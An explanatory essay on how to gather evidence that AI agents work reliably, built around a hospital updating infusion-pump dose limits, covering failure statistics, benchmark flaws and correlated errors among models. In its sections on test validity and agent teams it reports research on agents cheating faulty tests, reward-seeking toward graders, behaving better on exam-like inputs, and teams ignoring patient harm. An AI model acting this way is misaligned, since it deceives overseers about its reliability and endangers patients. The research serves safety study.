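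At the hospital, the production line consists of the model, the harness and the instructions. If the agents produce correct tables from 300 old committee documents, the hospital has some reason to trust the next table. When the supplier replaces the model, the next table comes from a different production line. The evidence about the unit converter and the release check remains valid, but the hospital has to retest how well the agents read documents. The new model is probably better on average, but it could be worse at reading units in a scanned table.

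The hospital also can't respond to a failure as Hoare's factory would. It may trace a wrong limit to an agent's misreading, but it can't remove the cause from the model, so it rewords a prompt or adds a check. The check is usually the better repair because it stops the same kind of error whichever model is running, while a reworded prompt may correct the agent's reading of one document and cause it to misread another. Hoare described a precaution that works for both repairs, which is to rerun, after every change, all the tests that have ever exposed a bug.

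A Surfing Complexity blog post that borrows Hoare's title, *How did software get so reliable without proof?*, objects that he ignored the people who operate these systems. His paper uses the word "operator" only in the phrase "operator error". According to the post, what became reliable was the whole system of software and people. When a nurse notices that a rate looks wrong for a small patient, the nurse makes up for a bad limit, and nobody records a software failure. People like that nurse may deserve some of the credit for the low death count that impressed Hoare. If agents take over people's work, the software may lose a protection that its good record depended on.

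### Runs without a failure

Suppose the hospital gives its agents n past documents, each with a table that people know to be correct, and the agents get every table right. If p is the chance of a wrong table and the runs are independent, the chance of n correct tables in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 runs without an error, the bound is 1%, because agents that get 1% of tables wrong on average would have about a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. If one of the 300 tables had been wrong, the bound would be about 1.6%.

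*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the numbers required for 95% and 99% confidence. The last column here applies them to a hospital that updates its limits once a month.

| Chance of a wrong table | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence | Average time between wrong tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 | 10 months |
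| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 83 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 833 years |

Ladkin and Littlewood had heard that many developers put their operating hours into such formulas, and they warn that this usually doesn't work. The formulas apply only if the chance of failure stays constant, the testers notice every failure, and the inputs follow exactly the same distribution in service as in the test, not just a similar one. Some critical software, for example, stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old records but sometimes occurs at a new customer's site, the software will fail there repeatedly despite its perfect history. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working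 when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

The hospital can meet some of these conditions. It can start every run with an empty memory, so that one update doesn't influence the next, and it can keep the same model throughout a test. It has less control over the inputs, since next year's committee may adopt a new template.

Running thirty documents ten times each doesn't give 300 independent runs, because an agent that misreads a smudged table once will probably misread it again. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of repeated runs in METR's data. In 83% of cases, an agent either always succeeded or always failed at a task, whereas about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent.

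### One failure in a billion hours

For some aircraft equipment, the target is about one failure in a billion hours. By the same arithmetic, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993) made this case at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With ten thousand copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

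Some researchers hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which track the failure rate from one repair to the next and extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues far beyond what anyone has observed.

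Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely receive input, like the hospital's. Flight software reads its inputs ten times a second, while a system that receives one input a month has to be right far fewer times. If testers could run each case in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would in theory be enough. Butler and Finelli warned that slow systems usually take longer to test, and that somebody has to decide whether each answer is right. If one update takes the agents an hour, a hundred copies of the system could complete 3,000 updates in 30 hours, but finding 3,000 realistic documents whose correct tables people already know would take much longer.

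### What earlier evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, look back at an argument they published in 1993, the same year as Butler and Finelli's. They treated probability as a degree of belief that people revise as evidence comes in. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, should put the chance that it survives another t hours at

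t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure is one half. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires a billion already completed. A favourable opinion of the system at the start raises the estimated chance, but the estimate then depends mostly on that opinion. Someone who needs an even chance of a million failure-free hours, and can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe the claim before the test begins.

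Such a belief can have good grounds. The developers may have made only small changes to a design that people have used for years, or the design may be simple enough to analyse fully. A team's past success gives more limited support. If a method has produced n good systems in n attempts, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that the next system will also be good is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight therefore justify only 90% confidence in the ninth, and only if the ninth project resembles the others. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how alike two software projects are. A hospital whose supplier replaces a model has the same difficulty, because it would need data on how well test results for earlier models had predicted their successors' behaviour.

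In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini still thought their basic message was right, but they denied ever having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on what people can establish. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers were correct. Some practitioners they respected rejected any use of probabilities for design faults as an invitation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini replied that a dispute over which practices lead to fewer accidents is already a dispute about probabilities.

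In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend using whatever one already knows, especially when a test has produced no failures. They note that different ways of representing ignorance can lead to conflicting advice. Two standard ones put the chance of failure after 300 clean runs at 1 in 302 and 1 in 602. They also warn that using a cautious upper bound in a decision can backfire. Suppose pharmacists working alone get 0.5% of tables wrong. A hospital that treated the 1% bound as its best estimate of the agents' error rate would keep the pharmacists' method, even if the agents were safer.

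### Predicting long tasks from short ones

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time, according to Alenezi's formula for independent steps. The formula assumes that nobody corrects errors. If a reviewer fixed nine out of ten errors, the success rate would be about 90%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a similar idea to METR's time horizons. In his model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a human would need, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. With h as the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

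p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon for success rate q is h × ln q / ln 0.5. For the best public models, which have a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the formula gives 8.7 hours at 80% and about 23 minutes at 99%.

The measurements fit Ord's model only roughly. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, while Ord's model predicts a factor of about three. METR's logistic curve can match the measured range, but with a factor of six it puts the 99% horizon at about 4 minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, compared with 23 minutes under Ord's model. There are too few tasks to tell which figure is closer. METR also saw newer models adapt to their mistakes instead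 of repeating them, so the assumption that nobody corrects an error was already too pessimistic in 2025.

According to Zhao, Ord has since reversed his view and concluded that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao argues that the horizon curve can't show this either. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. The long tasks that agents complete will then be mostly the easy ones, and the average curve will look as if agents became more reliable while they worked. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

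Zhao also checked whether the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. The four experiments used two open models, an artificial task and an analysis fixed in advance. Zhao asked the models for either a certain number of steps or twice as many. They were less accurate on the shared first steps when the whole task was longer, and much of the difference seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. A developer should therefore test the hospital's agents on documents as long as the real ones, rather than test them on five drugs and calculate how they would do on thirty.

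### Consistency, robustness and predictability

Two agents can each get 90% of tables right and still be very different to work with. If one fails only on tables for the children's ward, the hospital can give those to a person, but if the other could fail on any table, somebody has to check them all.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures that separate such cases. The measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which the researchers found to be common concerns in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They tested 15 models, running each task five times, on two benchmarks: GAIA, which contains research tasks that involve web browsing and files, and τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service.

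For one measure of consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take the share p of runs in which an agent completes a task, calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, and average the results. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. The models scored poorly, often failing at tasks they had completed in another run. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

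To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues compared success under altered conditions with success under normal ones. Most models coped well with injected tool failures and changed data formats but, oddly, many did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. This is worrying for a hospital whose committee never words two documents in quite the same way.

Predictability depends on how well an agent can judge its own work. Recent models are better calibrated, so when they report 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that gets 90% of tables right and reports 90% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, and the pharmacist still can't tell which tables to check. The agent also has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Models have generally improved at this on the airline tasks but not noticeably on GAIA,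 where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

The newest models also broke the airline's rules less often, though charging or refunding the wrong amount was still their most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

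Across 24 months of model releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy improved much faster. Two benchmarks, each run with one harness, are limited evidence about agents in general, and stronger models have come out since the study's newest ones, which date from mid-2026. The measures should remain useful after these scores are out of date. A hospital could calculate them on its own documents and, as Rabanser and colleagues suggest, require minimum values before an agent moves from a trial into real use.

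### When the test stops measuring

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. When Rabanser and colleagues put the faulty tasks back, the agents looked more overconfident than they were, because errors in the answer key caused some correct solutions to be marked wrong.

The same thing happened to a better-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to repair real faults in open-source software and automated tests check each repair. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first flaw raises scores and the second lowers them, but they may not cancel out. Both break Ladkin and Littlewood's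 conditions, because problems seen in training don't resemble new work and the tests count some correct solutions as failures.

Hoare worried that programmers under time pressure would adapt a program to pass its tests and neglect the rest of its specification. He recommended preparing many more tests than anyone would have time to run, and choosing among them at random at the last minute. Agents can find shortcuts even without this pressure, and Rabanser and colleagues give the example of looking up a benchmark's answers online. An agent that does this may pass every test without learning anything that helps with a document whose answers nobody has published.

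The problem is worse if the agent can recognise a test, because a larger test then doesn't help. Suppose the hospital tests its agents only on documents from past years, and the model has learned to work more carefully on material that looks like an exam. Three thousand clean runs would support a failure rate below 0.1% for documents that look like exams, but the hospital would have learned very little about how the agents handle new documents. The maintenance mode that Ladkin and Littlewood describe is similar, except that a special input switches the good behaviour off.

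Some training seems to encourage this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. Because the researchers created this conflict deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often it arises in ordinary use. But a model with this tendency could do well in tests and still fail its users whenever they want something different from what the grader rewards.

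The hospital can make its tests harder to recognise by mixing documents with known errors into the agents' ordinary work, as long as the harness stops the resulting tables before they reach a pump. It should also keep the correct answers where no agent can read them, and replace documents that a new model may have seen in training.

### What Waymo's miles support

Operating data comes from real work, so it avoids the problem of recognisable tests. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had logged more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. In the company's own analysis, which Fortune describes in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (November 2026), its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

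People usually notice injury crashes, which are common enough to count over that distance. The record is therefore good evidence about the average risk on the kinds of roads where the cars have driven, but weaker evidence about rare events. A kind of accident that had never happened in 270 million miles could still happen once every 90 million. And if Waymo changed its software along the way, adding all the miles together assumes that none of the changes made the cars more dangerous.

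On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so a count of injury crashes would not include these incidents. The company still paused its driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. The rate of injury crashes over hundreds of millions of miles can stay very low while the cars handle an unusual situation badly, and a regulator who looked only at injuries would not learn of the problem until someone was hurt.

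The hospital would learn much less from its operating record. Suppose one in 10,000 dose entries for a drug is ten times too high, and nurses make 500 entries for that drug a month. If the drug's upper limit is wrong, a tenfold error will test it only about once every 20 months, so a year without incidents is almost no evidence that the limit is right. Pharmacists would learn more by checking 300 randomly chosen released limits against the committee's documents. If they found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the limits were wrong. This check takes hours of a pharmacist's time, so a developer will be tempted to give it to another agent, which helps only if the second agent notices errors that the first one missed.

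## Independence: when several agents check each other

A second agent adds redundancy, which means having more parts than a job needs so that one can fail without the whole system failing. How much it helps depends on whether the agents' failures are independent, meaning that knowing one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. If a worker agent and a reviewer agent each independently misread one dose limit in 200, both will misread the same limit only once in 40,000.

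The opposite danger is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together for one reason. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. At the hospital, a smudged decimal point could cause two agents that read the same page to misread the same number.

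### Many versions and a vote

In the late 1970s, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and L. Chen proposed multi-version programming as a way to add redundancy to software. Separate teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. If the versions failed independently, a few ordinary programs could make one extremely reliable system.

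Supporters also hoped to save money. Testers could run huge numbers of cases without working out the right answers, because they could assume that if two versions agreed, both were correct. Somebody suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. Airbus used two programs to control the flaps and slats of its A310, and the system disconnected if the programs disagreed.

Knight and Leveson tested whether versions fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

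Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounded numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. The students can't have learned these mistakes from one teacher, because every shared fault in the first analysis involved both universities. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common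 ones.

Avizienis and three former students criticized the experiment for years. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their complaints that it had measured a "casual programming process", that the programs were too small and badly tested, and that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed on only 0.07% of tests on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although they conceded that UCLA's test cases may have been harder. UCLA's latest experiment counted faults but did not test whether failures coincided. Its specification was ten times longer partly because it prescribed the algorithms, which would make the versions more alike. A NASA study of 20 programs, which one of the critics had worked on, also rejected the assumption that failures are independent.

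The reply is convincing, because the critics had no data showing that a better process produces independent failures. The experiment still doesn't show how much professionals' failures would overlap on a large system. Knight and Leveson also claimed less than their critics suggested. They objected to calculating a system's reliability as if its versions failed independently, but they never called voting useless. In their data, three versions voting together failed about 17 times less often than a single version. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the level of reliability aircraft need.

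### Why the difficult cases matter most

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the share of all the versions people might write that fail on input x. If someone picks two versions at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

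P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the square of the average failure probability, which is the probability that both versions fail if failures are independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice two versions chosen this way fail together more often than they would if they failed independently.

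Suppose 1% of the limits in the committee's documents are smudged. Each agent misreads half of the smudged limits, always in the same way, and never misreads a clear one. Each agent is then wrong about 0.5% of limits. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 0.005², or 0.0025%, of limits. But they are both wrong about 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.25%, 100 times as many. With thirty new limits a month, a wrong one would get past the reviewer about once every 13 months instead of once every 111 years.

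Adding a third agent and taking a vote wouldn't help. At least two of the three agents would misread a smudged limit half the time, which is no better than one agent alone. If each agent misread more than half of the smudged limits, voting would be worse than using one agent.

The example also shows how a test can overstate the reviewer's accuracy. If the hospital plants errors at random, nearly all of them will be in clear entries, and the reviewer will catch more than 99% of them. But the reviewer catches only half of the errors that workers make by misreading a smudge. The hospital should therefore test its reviewer on mistakes that worker agents have actually made.

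### How often models make the same mistakes

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with agents in place of students. It combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 entry tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

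The most common mistake was again geometrical. Under the specification, a program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents instead calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs in all three languages had this fault.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one terrible program accounted for more than half of all failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. Voting helped much less when programs made the same mistakes, and some groups failed 419 times because at least two members were wrong on the same tests.

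*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, mostly small or old by now, on 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, the figure was 24%. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem permits. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. The hospital's agents all share one model, so their failures are likely to overlap too, and varying the style of their prompts may not help.

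Models that judge other people's work have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports on a panel of nine models whose errors had an average correlation φ of 0.391. A standard formula converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

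How much the models' errors overlap depends heavily on the task. If every model gets a question wrong, no voting method can get it right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that this happened on 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, but on none of 130 graduate-level science questions. A hospital can't rely on either figure and would have to measure its own on dose tables.

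### A reviewer from another supplier

The evidence is mixed on whether using a reviewer model from a different company makes errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models, from Google and a company called Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors, so the problem may persist as models improve.

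Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked at how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Using a model from a different supplier can reduce the correlation ρ, but if that model is less accurate, it also raises p₂. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With the first method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether the two models come from different families.

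The choice of reviewing model also matters. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs by GPT-5.5 and raised the share that passed their tests by 18.1 percentage points. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs, the share rose by 12.9 points. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three failing programs and broke thirteen working ones. The hospital's reviewer can't edit the table, which limits such damage, but a worker might still change a correct limit in response to a false alarm.

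Some reviewers are poor judges regardless of who made them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models review programs, some of which rested on a false assumption. Seven of the models accepted at least 77% of the wrong programs. The other three were stricter, but rejected at least 41% of the correct ones. The reviewers may have lacked information they needed, as the hospital's reviewer would if the committee's document were wrong.

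### Failures that spread between agents

Agents in a team often see each other's work, unlike the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment, who never saw each other's programs. This gives the agents new ways to fail together.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the only way to pass was to trick it, which the instructions forbade. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures are for one OpenAI model, and the results differed for other models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw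 an accepted cheat.

Adding an AI reviewer didn't stop the cheating. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 workers cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. A reviewer can therefore reject almost every cheat while the bad method still spreads, if other agents can see the rejected work.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours. A single planted cheater led to 30% of agents cheating three rounds later, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. Handing the work to a fresh agent with only the first agent's notes reduced the rate from 70% to 39%. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the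 results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

Agents can also fail together by each leaving a problem to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them. Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

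With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. On a second task, a news recommender, the same model had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. So a good result on one task is weak evidence of how a team will behave on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis results to diffusion of responsibility. Teams tested the complete program less often than the single agent did. When they noticed that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage, but explained the recommender results less well. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when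 the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

Two changes did help. In one, the manager named a coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. In the other, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Each change had uneven effects alone, but together they brought most teams close to or above the single agent's level. The study used only Claude models, and the goals conflicted by design, so a team could score as safer just by treating more patients at greater cost. The study is therefore better evidence that someone has to be responsible for the whole result than that any particular balance between safety and cost is right.

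*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that work for different people and share a scarce resource. In one of its four settings, patients with urgent problems call a fully booked clinic, and an agent has to move someone's routine appointment to make room. When each patient's details arrived over several calls, a single GPT-5.6 agent serving all the patients succeeded in 93% of cases, while separate agents for each patient succeeded in 57%. The gap was smaller for Claude Opus 5, at 85% and 70%. With clearer booking instructions, the separate Claude agents did better than the single one, so developers can sometimes close the gap without merging the agents.

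In another setting, agents placed a group order or booking. The agent that completed it had nearly always been sent the most important request, but in a third to a half of cases the message had not reached its working text in time. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Claude Opus 5, 73% of the reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without the check. The hospital's harness could use the same rule and hold back a draft from the pharmacist while any agent has an unread message or an unanswered query.

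### More independent checks for the pump table

The hospital's reviewer agent runs on the same model as the workers and reads the same document. It will probably catch a worker that skips a row or copies a number into the wrong place, since these errors depend little on how hard the document is to read. It is much less likely to notice that a worker misread a smudged entry or guessed wrong about an ambiguous unit.

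Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for causes that could make several parts fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance for diversity. The hospital could do this by asking the committee to enter its figures in a form with fixed fields, so that no agent has to read a scan. Where the hospital can't remove a shared cause, it can add checks that use different information or a different kind of reader.

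| Check | Why it might catch an error both agents missed | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer running on a different model | It may read some entries differently | Smudges and ambiguities that mislead both models |
| A program that flags any limit more than three times higher or lower than the old one | The old table doesn't depend on the new document | Smaller errors, and drugs with no old limit |
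| A pharmacist who reads the document before seeing the agents' table | People and models misread different things | Mistakes by the committee that look plausible |
| Test doses on a pump loaded with the draft | The expected alarms come from clinical cases, not from the document | Errors that no test dose happens to reach |

The program that compares old and new limits takes the least effort of these and would catch most tenfold errors, including the committee's own. It would also flag large changes that the committee intended, so a person has to review each flagged change.

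The best evidence on whether people and agents make independent mistakes comes from software. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best agent found 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64% of the ones they had missed. If people and agents failed independently, the two figures would be about the same. They are close enough to suggest that a person and an agent can catch many of each other's mistakes, at least in code.

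The order of the work affects this benefit. A pharmacist who first reads that the reviewer agent found no mismatches may look less carefully, which makes the human check partly dependent on the agent. The hospital could have the pharmacist write down the limits for a few randomly chosen drugs from the document before seeing the agents' table. It could also plant known errors in some practice drafts and compare how often the pharmacist catches errors the reviewer found with how often they catch errors it missed. A large difference would mean that the two checks share a weakness.

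## Evidence that a way of building works

Suppose the hospital's agents update its dose limits for two years, and pharmacists who check random samples find hardly any errors. A second hospital wants to copy the arrangement, but it has different pumps, a different model and its own committee. The first hospital's record is evidence about only one system, so the second hospital can't tell from it whether the reviewer agent prevented errors or whether careful pharmacists and unusually clear documents did.

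To find out whether a reviewer agent generally helps, somebody would have to compare several systems that have one with similar systems that don't. The comparison would provide evidence about a method of building systems. Only this kind of evidence can become what Shaw calls codified knowledge, because other people can apply it to new systems. Software developers have collected little of it in more than fifty years.

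### Borrowing from medicine

Kitchenham, Dybå and Jørgensen, in *Evidence-based Software Engineering* (2004), suggested that software researchers copy medicine. Medical researchers had learned that one trial, however rigorous, cannot settle whether a treatment works, so they pooled the results of many trials in reviews. The Cochrane Collaboration, an international body, published these reviews and kept a register of planned trials to help find unpublished results, because favourable results are more likely to be published.

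In the medical procedure, a question specifies a treatment, a group of patients and an outcome. The hospital could ask whether a reviewer agent (the treatment) reduces the number of wrong limits in the final draft (the outcome) when agents copy figures from clinical documents (the group). If it asked only about infusion pumps, it would probably find no studies, and if it asked about agents in general, it would have to consider studies of web browsing.

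Kitchenham and colleagues saw two ways software differs from medicine. Programmers always know which technique they are using, whereas a patient can take a pill without knowing whether it contains the drug, so programmers may try harder with the technique they like. Also, a technique affects only part of a project, while the result people care about comes much later and has many other causes. For example, no measurement taken at the end of the design stage is a good substitute for the reliability of the finished program.

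Agents make the first problem much smaller. A researcher can run the same model a thousand times with a reviewer and a thousand times without, starting each run with an empty memory, so both groups have the same skill. The person who writes the prompts can still favour one design by polishing its instructions more. The other problem is no smaller, because the number of mismatches a reviewer reports is still a poor substitute for the number of patients who receive the wrong dose.

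In 2004, few researchers repeated each other's experiments, because they had little incentive to, and companies did not want to help competitors by reporting what had gone badly. Dybå, Kitchenham and Jörgensen were still warning in *Evidence-Based Software Engineering for Practitioners* (2005) that researchers did not report their results in a way that let evidence accumulate.

### Formal methods in air traffic control

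The software company Praxis delivered an information display system called CDIS to Britain's Civil Aviation Authority in 1992. Its programmers first described the system in mathematical notation, then worked towards the code in informal steps. *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully* (Amey, 2004) reports about 0.75 faults per thousand lines of code, close to ten times better than comparable air traffic systems, with no loss of productivity.

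Amey worked for Praxis, so an outside assessment is more useful. Pfleeger and Hatton (1997), in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*, used the project's records to compare the parts Praxis had designed formally with those it had designed informally. They concluded that formal methods can help, but with many reservations, because they could not separate the effect of formal design from that of the company's thorough testing. Berry and Tichy (2003), in *Comments on Formal Methods Application*, call the results inconclusive.

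CDIS may well have been an excellent system, but nobody had assigned the methods to its parts at random, and the same company wrote and tested every part. Pfleeger and Hatton observed that people usually think about evaluating a technique only after they have used it, when a careful numerical analysis may no longer be possible. The hospital could avoid this problem by deciding, before it introduces a reviewer agent, which months' tables will go through review and which will go straight to the pharmacist.

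Amey lists several other successes, including flight software for the Lockheed C130J that cost a quarter of what its developers had expected. But he set out to collect successes, so his list can't be used to estimate how often formal methods fail, and the C130J saving is measured against a forecast, which is a weak basis for comparison. His most informative example is a system that ships' crews use to check whether a helicopter manoeuvre is safe. In that project, proof eliminated more errors per hour of work than unit testing did. A few problems still surfaced late because they involved requirements outside the mathematical model, such as continuing to run while someone swapped a circuit board.

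When formal methods are applied also matters, so "formal methods" may be too broad a treatment to study. For example, we would learn little about either CDIS or the protection software for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor from a study that grouped them together. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) reports that the reactor software's American supplier wrote it without a formal specification, and the regulator required verification afterwards. The verification took about four years, involved more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million, largely because the team had to translate the specification documents by hand.

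Even favourable evidence may not change what people do. From the early 1980s, Oxford University helped IBM specify parts of CICS, a transaction system that banks and shops use, in a notation called Z. An IBM and Oxford report found that developers who used Z caught more of their mistakes early, when they are easier to fix, and the partners won a national award in 1992. When some of the participants met again in 2011, they found hardly any trace of Z at the IBM laboratory. Jones thinks this happened because Z had too few supporters inside the company, some of them moved to other jobs, and less enthusiastic managers took over.

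### Programming languages and bugs on GitHub

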